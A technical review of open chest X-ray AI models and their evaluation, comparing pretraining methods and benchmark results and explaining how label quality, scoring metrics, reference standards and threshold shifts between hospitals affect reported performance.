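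In this design, the teacher updates once per dataset, whether the dataset has 463 training images, like Shenzhen, or 368,879, like MIMIC-CXR. Because more than one head has an output for pneumonia, the model gives several predictions for it. Someone who wants a single prediction at a new hospital has to choose a head or train a new one on local labels.

Ma and colleagues tested the encoder by fine-tuning it, which means attaching a new head and continuing to train all the weights on the target dataset. The average AUC on VinDr-CXR was 0.785 for a network trained from scratch, 0.904 for one that started from labelled photographs and 0.951 for the six-dataset Ark model. Most of the improvement therefore came from pretraining on photographs, and the rest from pretraining on chest X-rays. Ark's pretraining had already used VinDr-CXR's training labels. On ChestX-ray14, Ark only tied with a network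 pretrained without labels on 926,028 chest X-rays.

The papers describe training Ark+ on the labels that came with each dataset. ASU News, in *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses*, instead credits the success of the version published in *Nature* in 2025 to the "detailed doctors' notes" for every image. About 95% of the images come from the three collections where software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so Ark+ inherits the software's errors as well as the radiologists' knowledge.

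Even so, Ark, with 88 million weights, matched or beat Google's much larger proprietary chest X-ray model on six tasks when the team froze both encoders and trained a simple linear classifier on their features. Google's model had 480 million weights and was trained on 821,544 images, mostly private, labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". In *Ark+*, Ma, Pang and colleagues (2026) also simulated training across institutions that keep their data private, and applied the method to photographs of the retina.

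### Learning from images without labels

Self-supervised learning avoids labelling errors during pretraining by using no labels. RAD-DINO, an encoder from Microsoft, and RayDINO, which a team from Meta and Paris hospitals and universities published in August 2026, both use a method called DINOv2. It again uses a student and a teacher that is a running average of the student, but here the student must match the teacher's output when the two receive different crops of the same image. Some of the student's patches may also be hidden. Giving every image the same output would trivially solve this task, so DINOv2 also forces the outputs to spread out. The encoder must therefore capture what the crops share, such as the patient's anatomy and any widespread disease.

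Such an encoder can pick up findings that no radiologist wrote down, but it can also pick up anything else that varies between images, including signs of the patient's sex or the hospital's equipment. Labels are still needed at the end to train a small adapter that turns the encoder's features into named findings.

In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026) trained RayDINO on 840,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. To compare it with five rival encoders, they froze all six and trained the same kinds of adapter on each. The differences on common findings were small. RayDINO had an AUC of 0.818 on MIMIC-CXR, against 0.807 for the best rival, and came second on VinDr-CXR, with 0.915 against the leader's 0.928.

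The gap was wider for rare findings. The team scored these by AUPRC, the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the fraction of images with the finding. On MIMIC-CXR findings present in fewer than 1% of images, RayDINO reached 0.227, while the best rival, the six-dataset Ark model, reached 0.161. For catheters in an abnormal position, RayDINO reached 0.486 and Ark 0.171. RayDINO also did better when the team trained adapters on US images and tested them on Brazilian ones, though all the encoders in that test had AUCs below 0.8.

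RayDINO's lead may not be due to self-supervision alone. Its encoder is also larger, with 307 million weights to Ark's 91 million by the same count. Freezing the encoders affects the result too. On the 25,596 test images of ChestX-ray14, Ark scored 0.819 with its encoder frozen in this study, but 0.831 when its own developers fine-tuned it, much closer to RayDINO's 0.837.

### Comparing open models on common and rare findings

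A September 2026 comparison by Prabhu and colleagues covers more encoders and fine-tunes all of them. The six authors work for Qure.ai, a company in Bangalore that sells chest X-ray software, and two of the ten encoders, Med-AR-2B and Med-AR-8B, are their own. They built these by connecting an image encoder to a language model and training the pair to write structured reports, lists of abnormalities, and descriptions of marked regions for 1.4 million private X-rays, then discarding the language model and keeping the encoder. The "2B" and "8B" in the names refer to the two or eight billion weights in the discarded language model.

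The team gave each encoder the same type of head and fine-tuned it separately on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They divided each dataset's findings into three groups by the number of positive training images. The table gives seven of the ten encoders' average AUC for the most common third of findings, then for the rarest third.

| Encoder | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-AR-8B | 0.857, 0.879 | 0.892, 0.897 | 0.850, 0.906 |
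| Med-AR-2B | 0.831, 0.837 | 0.885, 0.885 | 0.857, 0.914 |
| MedCLIP (Qure.ai's version) | 0.843, 0.853 | 0.876, 0.873 | 0.843, 0.900 |
| Ark+ | 0.843, 0.833 | 0.884, 0.882 | 0.842, 0.905 |
| CheXFound | 0.843, 0.838 | 0.881, 0.874 | 0.849, 0.895 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.763, 0.746 | 0.844, 0.829 | 0.778, 0.806 |
| MedKLIP | 0.785, 0.741 | 0.811, 0.763 | 0.813, 0.834 |

MedCLIP and MedKLIP learned by matching images to text from reports, while CheXFound and RAD-DINO pretrained on chest X-rays without labels. One of Qure.ai's own encoders ranks first in every column, but its lead over Ark+ and CheXFound is small for common findings. RAD-DINO is well behind Ark+ and CheXFound. Self-supervision alone does not explain RAD-DINO's weaker results, since CheXFound is also self-supervised.

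Models score much lower on rare findings than on common ones by AUPRC, but not by AUC. In MIMIC-CXR, a rare finding is one with fewer than 1,106 positive images among 152,240, or 0.7%. Med-AR-8B's AUPRC on that dataset was 0.443 for common findings and 0.144 for rare ones, so for a typical rare finding only about one in seven positive predictions would be correct. On the rare group, Ark+ scored 0.111 and RAD-DINO 0.040. PadChest's "rare" findings are much less rare, because the team kept only the 29 most frequent labels.

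The study has several limitations. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels from the reports, and no expert checked them. All the tests are internal. Qure.ai's version of MedCLIP was trained on the same 1.4 million private X-rays as Med-AR, and on the company's own test set it did better on rare findings than either Med-AR encoder, with an AUPRC of 0.190 against 0.169 and 0.164. The large private archive may therefore explain part of Med-AR's advantage over the other models. But Ark+ also had an advantage, because its pretraining data included all but about 900 of CheXpert's images, and so at least nine in ten of the CheXpert test images, yet it still finished behind Med-AR-8B.

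The paper says the new labels will be released but does not mention releasing Med-AR's weights. For anyone who needs a model to download, the strongest independent encoders in this test were Ark+ and CheXFound.

Ark did best in the Arizona team's experiments, RayDINO in the Meta team's, and Med-AR in Qure.ai's. Each team was testing its own model, which it knew how to get the best out of, and the choice between freezing and fine-tuning can change the ranking. Comparisons by outsiders avoid the developers' advantage, but they have problems too. Xu and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, ran eight models as released on six public datasets and on private images from hospitals in China. On the 11 findings that all eight could report, MAVL, which combines report text with descriptions of each disease's appearance, had the highest average AUC, 0.88. MedKLIP was close behind at 0.87, although it did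 poorly after fine-tuning in Qure.ai's test. X-Raydar scored 0.49, and 0.36 on the Chinese images.

An AUC of 0.36 is worse than random guessing. X-Raydar's developers report 0.842 on images from Boston, so the most likely explanation is a fault in how the Stanford team ran the model. Inverted brightness, the wrong pixel scale or outputs matched to the wrong findings could each produce such a low AUC.

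TorchXRayVision, a free Python library by Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, makes such faults less likely. It loads the main public datasets and a collection of pretrained networks, mostly DenseNets, through one interface. It puts pixel values on a common scale and gives findings common names. If a dataset does not label a finding, the library records the label as missing instead of recording the finding as absent. Researchers can test an older model in a few lines of code, which helped make those networks a standard baseline. A newer model with its own preprocessing needs more care, and reproducing one of the developers' published results is a sensible first check.

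### Models that write and reason in text

Some newer open models answer in words. CheXOne writes out its reasoning before it answers a question or drafts a report (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*). The Stanford team started from a general open model with three billion weights and trained it on 14.7 million examples from 30 public datasets. About 4.5 million of these include a chain of reasoning, which a language model composed from the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several responses to each question and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. On multiple-choice questions about which findings are present, CheXOne answered 94.7% correctly, compared with 38.4% for MedGemma, Google's open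 medical model. It was much weaker at judging whether a patient had improved since an earlier X-ray (64.6%). In a study with 11 radiologists, its draft reports were as good as or better than a resident's in 55% of cases.

General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude can read the same images, and RSNA has built a benchmark to test them. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) started with 13,735 studies and used language models to suggest labels from the reports. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries then reviewed 1,000 of the studies, with three radiologists per study. At least two of the three fully accepted the suggested labels in only 381 studies. The final benchmark has 200 of these, chosen to favour rare findings and patients with several findings, and RSNA keeps half of them private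 so that developers cannot train on them. This selection gives reliable labels but leaves out the images on which experts disagreed, so scores may overstate a model's accuracy. Some findings, such as hiatal hernia, have fewer than ten cases. Even with ten cases, a model that detected eight could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Wei and colleagues released the benchmark without scores for any model, so the nearest evidence comes from tests on other images. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,500 CheXpert images for each of three findings: cardiomegaly, pulmonary oedema and pleural effusion. Each set had equal numbers of positive and negative images from men and from women, and the models had to answer yes or no without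 any training examples. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. All three had high specificity but missed many pneumothoraces, both large and small. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

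## How X-Raydar was tested, and what its results show

X-Raydar's developers tested the finished network on three sets of images, and its average score was different on each (Cid, Macpherson and colleagues, 2023, *Development and validation of open-source deep neural networks*). Two sets came from the six NHS hospitals that had supplied the training data, and the third came from Boston.

| Test set | Exams | Source of labels | Mean AUC (SD) |
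|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of NHS exams | 103,328 | Software (X-Raydar-NLP), from the original reports | 0.919 (0.039) |
| NHS consensus set | 1,427 | Radiologists looking at the images | 0.864 (0.102) |
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 252,374 | Software, from the original reports | 0.842 (0.074) |

Only the Boston test is external. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the AUC varied between findings. It is largest on the consensus set, probably in part because that set is small and many of the 37 findings are rare. If the network's true AUC for a finding is 0.90 and ten of the 1,427 images show that finding, chance alone could put the measured AUC anywhere from about 0.77 to nearly 1. With 100 such images, the range narrows to about 0.86 to 0.94.

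### Why the scores differ

More than one thing changes between any two rows of the table, so the results don't show a steady decline with one part due to stricter labels and another to foreign patients.

The random NHS sample and the consensus set differ in both their labels and how their images were sampled. Sampling can change the AUC because the AUC depends on what the images without the finding look like, though not on how common the finding is. For example, a network might separate effusions from healthy chests with an AUC of 0.95, but from chests with some other abnormality with an AUC of only 0.80. If 70% of the patients without an effusion are healthy, the overall AUC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 0.905. If only 30% are healthy, it is 0.845. This drop of 0.06, with the same network and labels, is about as large as the drop between X-Raydar's two NHS tests.

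The labels could have raised or lowered X-Raydar's measured AUC on the random sample. That sample shares its labeller with the training data, which can inflate the AUC, while random mistakes in the test labels lower it. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measured the net effect for other networks. Radiologists at Cambridge University Hospitals labelled 650 chest X-rays from the images and, separately, from the matching reports. For consolidation, the networks' average AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, it was 0.77 and about 0.74. Switching to labels from radiologists who look at the images can therefore raise a score, so the switch may not be what lowered X-Raydar's.

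The nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison in the table is between the random NHS sample and Boston, since software took the labels from reports in both. The AUC fell by 0.077. But the Boston images come from different patients and scanners, and the Boston reports follow different conventions. Even within one Boston report, the labels depend on which part the labeller uses. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label two sections of the same MIMIC-CXR reports, the detailed "findings" and the short "impression", and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

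κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two sets of labels agree on 90% of images and would agree on 85% by chance, κ is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33. For the two sections of the Boston reports, κ averaged 0.31 over four findings. Some of X-Raydar's drop in Boston may therefore come from the labels rather than the network.

According to AuntMinnie's *Can open-source AI algorithms help clinical deployment?*, X-Raydar's developers called the results promising evidence towards a single system that could be "applied in health systems globally with confidence". An AUC of 0.842 in another country is encouraging, but results from one American hospital are weak evidence that the system would work worldwide.

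### How the radiologists reached a consensus

Two radiologists independently recorded the findings for each image in the consensus set. When they disagreed, a third radiologist, a consultant (the UK term for a senior specialist), helped them decide. This guards against any one reader's mistakes, and the labels come directly from radiologists reading the images, without labelling software.

The third reader matters more when the other two disagree more often. Fytas and colleagues used almost the same procedure in Cambridge, on a team that included Ian Selby, one of X-Raydar's radiologists. Their two image readers' agreement was fair for pleural effusion (κ = 0.67) and very poor for atelectasis (κ = 0.15). For a finding like atelectasis, the "consensus" is largely the opinion of the senior radiologist who broke the ties.

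The Cambridge data also suggest that when the two readers disagreed, the senior radiologist usually sided with the one who had marked the finding. Fytas and colleagues tried to reproduce the senior radiologist's decisions with simple rules. A rule that counted a finding as present if either reader had marked it matched the final labels closely, with a κ of about 0.90 for both atelectasis and consolidation. A rule that required both readers to mark it matched them much less closely, with a κ of 0.21 for atelectasis and 0.57 for consolidation.

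If X-Raydar's third reader did the same, the consensus set contains many findings that one of two careful radiologists did not mark. Any single reader, including the radiologist who wrote the original report, would then seem to miss many findings when compared with it. Other ways of resolving disagreements might give different labels. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* compares such methods and finds that the choice matters. It also notes that a forceful member can sway the rest of a panel during discussion, and describes an alternative in which the readers discuss each image anonymously online.

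### The comparison with the original reporters

Every image in the consensus set already had a radiologist's report from routine care. Cid and colleagues call the radiologists who wrote these reports the "historic reporters", and they scored the reports and the network against the same consensus labels. X-Raydar had significantly better balanced accuracy than the historic reporters on 27 of the 37 findings. It was non-inferior on nine, meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a margin the researchers would accept, and inferior on one. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.763, which was 13.3% better than the reporters. For the findings the team classed as critical, it averaged 0.826, which was 5.6% better.

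King's College London's press release, *AI trained on X-rays can diagnose medical issues as accurately as doctors* (2023), gives slightly different figures. It reports that the network matched or beat the doctors on 35 of 37 conditions after training on 2.8 million X-rays. The journal article's abstract gives 36 findings (27 plus nine) and 2,513,546 studies, and those are the figures to use.

At face value, this result means the software beats working radiologists at most of their job. It also lets us estimate how much those radiologists missed. If the 13.3% is in percentage points, their reports had an average balanced accuracy of 0.63. If it is a relative improvement, they had 0.67. Reports seldom mention findings that are absent, so suppose their specificity was 0.98. Their average sensitivity would then have been about 28% in the first case and 37% in the second, which means the historic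 reporters would have missed roughly two-thirds of what the consensus panel saw.

Radiologists probably don't miss findings on that scale. Even for lung cancers, which can be hard to see, the miss rate quoted at the start was about one in five. It is much more likely that radiologists left many findings out of their reports because they weren't relevant to the referring doctor's question. For example, X-Raydar's list includes a curved spine and calcium in the wall of the aorta, and the comparison counts leaving either out of a report as a miss.

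The result for critical findings fits this explanation. The same arithmetic gives the reporters a sensitivity of 56–58% for critical findings, which is about 2 or 1.5 times the earlier estimate, depending on how the figures are read. Radiologists have good reason to mention these findings, and the network's advantage is smaller when they do. Cid and colleagues describe the network's performance as similar to the reporters' for pneumothorax, parenchymal opacification, and masses or nodules.

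The Cambridge study shows the omissions directly, because people rather than software read the reports. Across 12 findings, the image readers marked 794 positives, and the report labels were negative for 469 of them (59%). For atelectasis, 123 of 165 positives (75%) had no positive label from the report. The sensitivity of Cambridge's radiologists for atelectasis would be about 25% if they were scored the way X-Raydar's developers scored the historic reporters.

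The image readers also rejected 245 (40%) of the 618 findings that the Cambridge reports recorded as present. The rate was highest for consolidation. The senior radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed many of them to the image readers' lack of clinical history. Pale lung on an X-ray may be infection, fluid or blood, and a reporter who knows the patient has a fever can be more specific than someone who has only the image. X-Raydar's list avoids part of this problem because it puts consolidation and pulmonary oedema under one heading.

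Topff, Beets-Tan and Hartkamp provide some evidence about how much the omissions matter to patients. They used a commercial AI system as a second reader on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions, to look for errors in the original reports. The system found errors, but few of the reports had missed a finding relevant to the patient's care. The study used a different AI system and different hospitals, so it can't settle the question for the NHS images. It does suggest that reports can differ a lot from what the images show and still contain few dangerous mistakes.

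### What balanced accuracy rewards

The choice of balanced accuracy also favours the network. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have some finding.

| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 25 | 25 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Network | 41 | 9 | 285 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The network performs better than the reader. It detects 16 more patients with the finding but raises 266 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra patient. The finding is present in 57% of the cases where the reader reports it, compared with 13% for the network.

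This trade raises balanced accuracy because the measure gives the 50 ill patients together the same weight as the 950 others. One missed patient therefore counts as much as 950 / 50, or 19, false alarms. For a finding that only five patients in 1,000 have, one miss would count as much as 199 false alarms. The relative weight of a miss thus depends on how common the finding is, when it should depend on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. Accepting 199 false alarms per patient found might be reasonable for a tension pneumothorax, which can kill within minutes, but would not be for scoliosis.

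Suppose that the reader saw 40 of the 50 findings but left 15 of those 40 out of the reports as unimportant. The reader's true sensitivity is then 0.80. Scoring the 15 omissions as detections instead of misses, with nothing else changed, raises the balanced accuracy to 0.89, well above the network's.

A network trained on radiologists' reports can outscore reports partly because developers can adjust its threshold. Findings randomly omitted from the training reports lower the network's scores without changing their order, so developers can compensate by lowering the threshold. A report's threshold is fixed by what the radiologist thought worth writing down.

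On images from these six hospitals, X-Raydar agrees with a panel of radiologists at least as well as the old reports do for 36 of 37 findings, if we accept balanced accuracy as the measure. A researcher looking for every image with an enlarged heart in an NHS archive would probably do better using the network than searching the reports. A hospital could also use such a network to look for findings that a report had left out, though it would have to deal with the false alarms.

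The comparison does not show whether X-Raydar reads X-rays better than radiologists. For that, the radiologists would have to check the same images for the same 37 findings. AI does not always win when the comparison is fairer. In a study by Louis Plesner, publicised by RSNA, radiologists outperformed four AI tools at identifying airspace disease, pneumothorax and pleural effusion, with the tools at the thresholds their manufacturers had set. Those were other products, so the result does not contradict X-Raydar's, but it makes it harder to believe that X-Raydar is better than radiologists in general. Giovanni Montana, who led the X-Raydar project, went beyond the data when he said in the press release that the program eliminates human error and bias. The network learned from radiologists' reports, so its training labels also omit whatever those radiologists systematically overlooked.

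### When the truth includes a CT scan

The consensus panel had only the X-ray to go on. If a nodule was hidden behind the heart, the panel, the reporter and the network could all miss it, and the test would count all three as correct. A study led from Geneva shows how much a network's measured performance can change when the reference standard draws on more than the X-ray.

Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on 85% of 700,555 images from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14. On 35,028 held-out images from the same collections, it had an AUC of 0.985. They then tested it on 430 patients from two earlier studies of suspected pneumonia, one in Geneva and one in Paris. Every patient had had a CT scan within hours of the X-ray. An expert panel had decided afterwards who had pneumonia,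 using the scans, blood tests, clinical notes and what later happened to the patient. The table gives the AUCs against the panel's diagnosis.

| Reader | Geneva, 200 patients over 65 | Paris, 230 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians, X-ray | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Network, X-ray | 0.738 | 0.735 |
| Senior radiologists, X-ray | 0.782 and 0.726 | 0.717 |
| Radiologists, CT | 0.820 | 0.919 |

The network's score fell from nearly perfect to about 0.74. Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated AI because those studies used radiologists' readings as the truth. That is probably right, but other things changed besides the reference standard. The hospitals were new to the network. About 60% of the X-rays were of bedridden patients, which makes the images poorer. Everyone in these studies had symptoms that suggested pneumonia, so the network had to tell pneumonia from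 heart failure and other illnesses rather than from healthy lungs.

The 0.985 is also odd because the team counts 62,298 images with pneumonia in CheXpert, about three times the number of training studies that the original labels mark as positive or uncertain. They may have used a broader definition of pneumonia, and it is hard to judge whether that would make the internal test easier or harder. It is safer to put little weight on the size of the fall and more on the scores in the table.

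The radiologists had no trouble with unfamiliar hospitals or labelling software, yet they scored no higher than 0.78 from the X-ray. The differences between their scores and the network's were not statistically significant, but with about 200 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points. In Paris, radiologists with a CT scan reached 0.919, though they had an advantage because the panel had used the same scans to reach its diagnosis. Much of what limited the network was therefore the X-ray itself, which better training would not change.

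The emergency physicians scored lowest even though they knew the patients' symptoms. In Geneva they detected 77% of the pneumonias, compared with 74% for the network, but they also diagnosed pneumonia in 61% of the patients who did not have it, compared with 36% for the network. A network that is no better than a senior radiologist could still help at night, when no senior radiologist is available.

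X-Raydar has no output for pneumonia, and nobody has published a test of it against CT. Its AUC of 0.864 on the consensus set measures agreement with radiologists about an image, not how often the network is right about the patient. For findings that X-rays show poorly, the network is likely to be worse at identifying what the patient has than at matching radiologists.

The reference standard can affect both how good a model looks and which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a range of open models twice, once by image labels and once by report labels. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order). But for atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among models that had learned from paired images and text before the team fine-tuned them. A hospital that chose the top-ranked of those models on one set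 of labels could find that it was mediocre on the other.

### The one outside test

Xu and colleagues appear to be the only independent group to have published a test of X-Raydar. In the first version of their paper, it had AUCs of 0.49 on public datasets and 0.36 on Chinese ones, probably because of a fault in how they ran it, as discussed in an earlier section. The 2026 version covers ten models and 12 datasets from six countries. At a threshold that gives 95% sensitivity, X-Raydar's specificity was between 0.05 and 0.07. High sensitivity matters here because the press release suggests using X-Raydar to set aside X-rays with no abnormality, and a network used that way must miss very little.

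Randomly labelling 95% of X-rays "abnormal" would achieve that. It would flag 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, for a specificity of 0.05. Cid and colleagues report an AUC of 0.842 for Boston. A network with that AUC should reach a specificity of about 0.4 at the same sensitivity, if its scores follow normal distributions.

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues attributed X-Raydar's AUC of 0.36 on the Chinese images to overfitting to its British training data. But a network that had learned nothing transferable would have an AUC of about 0.5, and two other conventionally trained networks did far better in the same test. The way Xu and colleagues matched X-Raydar's list of findings to the Chinese one may be part of the problem. For pneumonia, they used the highest of X-Raydar's scores for several findings, including bronchial changes and interstitial shadowing, which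 many patients without pneumonia have. This would reduce accuracy somewhat, but it cannot explain the results for pneumothorax and pleural effusion, two of the four findings in the Chinese test, because both are on X-Raydar's own list. The AUCs for the four findings varied so little that none can have been much above 0.5.

The new version does not examine the cause either, so X-Raydar still has no independent result, good or bad, that anyone should rely on. Outsiders could settle the matter with fairly little effort. Xu and colleagues have published their scores for every model, dataset and finding, and their datasets now include MIMIC-CXR, so readers can compare X-Raydar's score there with the developers' 0.842. The project's free website, the University of Warwick's *X-Raydar Online*, is too restricted for a proper test because it limits each researcher to five studies a day and 20 in total.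 But the weights are available for non-clinical research, and the X-Raydar team has also released 979 exams with images, consensus annotations and reports. Researchers can run the network on those exams first to check that their copy works before they try it on patients from elsewhere.

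## What changes when a network moves to another hospital

X-Raydar's AUC of 0.842 on the Boston images measures how well it ranked the patients there. A hospital using a network also needs a threshold for flagging findings. A network may still rank a new hospital's patients correctly while its old threshold misses most of the findings.

### One fall in sensitivity, two causes

Suppose a network's raw scores are normally distributed with mean 1 for patients with an effusion and mean −1 for patients without one, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. With a threshold of 0, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.84. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with an effusion scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without one. The difference between their scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is 0.92.

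At a second hospital, the X-ray machine processes images differently, and every score drops by 1. The patients' ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.92. But half of the patients with effusions now score below the threshold, so sensitivity falls to 0.50. Specificity rises to 0.98.

At a third hospital, scores are 1 lower only for patients with effusions, perhaps because their effusions are smaller. Sensitivity is again 0.50, but the scores of patients with and without effusions overlap more, so the AUC drops to 0.76.

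| Hospital | Mean score with and without effusion | AUC | Sensitivity, specificity at threshold 0 | After moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1, −1 | 0.92 | 0.84, 0.84 | no change needed |
| Second | 0, −2 | 0.92 | 0.50, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.84 (threshold −1) |
| Third | 0, −1 | 0.76 | 0.50, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.69 (threshold −0.5) |

A new threshold completely solves the second hospital's problem. At the third hospital, lowering the threshold would find more effusions but cause more false alarms than the training hospital had. Sensitivity alone is not enough to tell which problem a hospital has.

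### The same alarm where the finding is rarer

Positive predictive value, the share of a network's alarms that are right, can fall sharply when the finding is rarer at the new hospital, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both are 0.90 and 10% of patients have the finding, the network correctly flags 90 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags another 90, so half of its alarms are right. If only 1% have the finding, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 99, so about 8% of its alarms are right.

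Predicted probabilities become inaccurate in the same way. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds that a patient has the finding are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 99 at the second. If the finding looks the same at both, dividing every patient's predicted odds by 11 corrects them for the second hospital. A probability of 0.50 that was correct at the first hospital should be 0.08 at the second.

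A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it can also make the network miss many more cases. At 1% prevalence, the network in the effusion example would need a threshold of 1.9 for half of its alarms to be correct. It would then find only 18% of the effusions, despite its AUC of 0.92.

### From NIH to Stanford and Hanoi

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found that the threshold failed in real images while the ranking mostly held. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 76,491 images from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection. For each finding, they chose the threshold that maximised F1 on other NIH patients, then tested the networks with those thresholds on 21,834 further NIH images, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. The NIH labels came from reports, and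 the Stanford and Hanoi labels from panels of three or five radiologists. The study's main subject is heat maps, which a later section covers.

| Network | AUC, NIH then Stanford (8 shared findings) | AUC, NIH then Hanoi (10 shared findings) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.857, 0.824 | 0.829, 0.893 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.844, 0.803 | 0.817, 0.886 |

The AUC fell a little at Stanford and rose in Hanoi. The rise is weak evidence that the networks read Vietnamese X-rays better than American ones. Chapagai and colleagues think the Hanoi labels are cleaner. The Hanoi set also contains only PA views of adults, and if most of those adults are healthy, as in VinDr-CXR's training set, the healthy and ill patients are easier to tell apart. The study did not separate these explanations.

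The thresholds transferred much less well. DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 cases. Its sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Yet the AUC at Stanford was above 0.82 for both findings. If the scores are roughly normal and equally spread at both hospitals, the oedema scores dropped by about 2.2 standard deviations relative to the threshold, more than twice the shift in the invented example.

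Moving a network to another hospital can lower its sensitivity for some findings and raise it for others. At Stanford, the vision transformer detected no oedema, but its sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700. A hospital therefore cannot correct a network by moving all its thresholds by the same amount.

Nobody has established why the oedema scores fell so far. The view may be one reason, since about 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view were AP, compared with 38% at NIH. The network was also already missing more than half of the oedema cases at NIH, which left little room for a fall. This was because the team chose thresholds to maximise F1, which favours a strict threshold for a rare finding, and only 2% of the NIH test images had oedema, compared with 17% of the Stanford images.

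The share of DenseNet's flags that were correct rose from 36% at NIH to 53% at Stanford, probably because the findings were more common and the labels better at Stanford. A hospital that checked only the flagged patients would have thought the network had improved. It would have discovered the missed oedema only by checking unflagged patients too.

### Seven designs and four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan, whose audit of public labels appears earlier, got much worse results. They trained seven convolutional designs on each of four datasets and tested every network on all four, using only PA views and the six labels from their audit. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUC among the seven designs, with internal tests on the diagonal.

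| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.742–0.848 | 0.561–0.696 | 0.475–0.613 | 0.543–0.880 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.498–0.582 | 0.760–0.893 | 0.475–0.741 | 0.485–0.860 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484–0.538 | 0.506–0.685 | 0.869–0.921 | 0.723–0.895 |
| PadChest | 0.533–0.646 | 0.480–0.681 | 0.806–0.830 | 0.923–0.944 |

In 31 of the 84 external tests, the AUC was below 0.55, little better than guessing. In others it was much higher. For example, every network trained on PadChest scored above 0.8 on ChestX-ray14.

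Rafferty and Rajan also chose their thresholds by maximising F1 at the training hospital, and in every external test those thresholds produced too many false positives. Average sensitivity was never below 0.85, and average specificity was never above 0.44. ResNet101, trained on ChestX-ray14, had an AUC of 0.895 on PadChest, close to its internal 0.913. But its sensitivity there was 0.991 and its specificity 0.089, so it flagged nearly every patient for nearly every finding. As with the oedema at Stanford, the network ranked patients well but the threshold was useless, though here the scores were too high for the threshold instead of too low.

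Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the network's design. This holds on average, but in their results, performance can vary widely between designs within one pair. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, which are closely related, had almost the same internal AUC after training on MIMIC-CXR (0.872 and 0.875), but on PadChest one scored 0.860 and the other 0.485. The team trained each network only once, with one random seed, so it is unclear whether such gaps come from the designs or from chance.

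### Why the two studies disagree

In the one case where the studies overlap directly, both teams trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on Stanford images. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet scored 0.824, while none of Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks scored above 0.538. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

**The test labels** are the obvious suspect. Chapagai and colleagues used radiologists' consensus, and Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had taken from reports. If *v* is the share of positive labels that are right, *u* is the share of negative labels that hide a finding, and the mistakes are unrelated to the network's scores, then

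measured AUC = 0.5 + (*v* − *u*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

In the audit, the two radiologists accepted a little over 40% of the positive Stanford labels. With *v* = 0.4 and a guessed *u* of 0.05, a true AUC of 0.824 would be measured as 0.61. Bad labels could therefore account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it. There is also reason to doubt that random errors were this common, because with those values even a perfect network could not score above 0.675, yet networks trained on Stanford's own labels reached 0.848 against them. Either the labels were better than the audit suggests or the networks had learned the labeller's mistakes.

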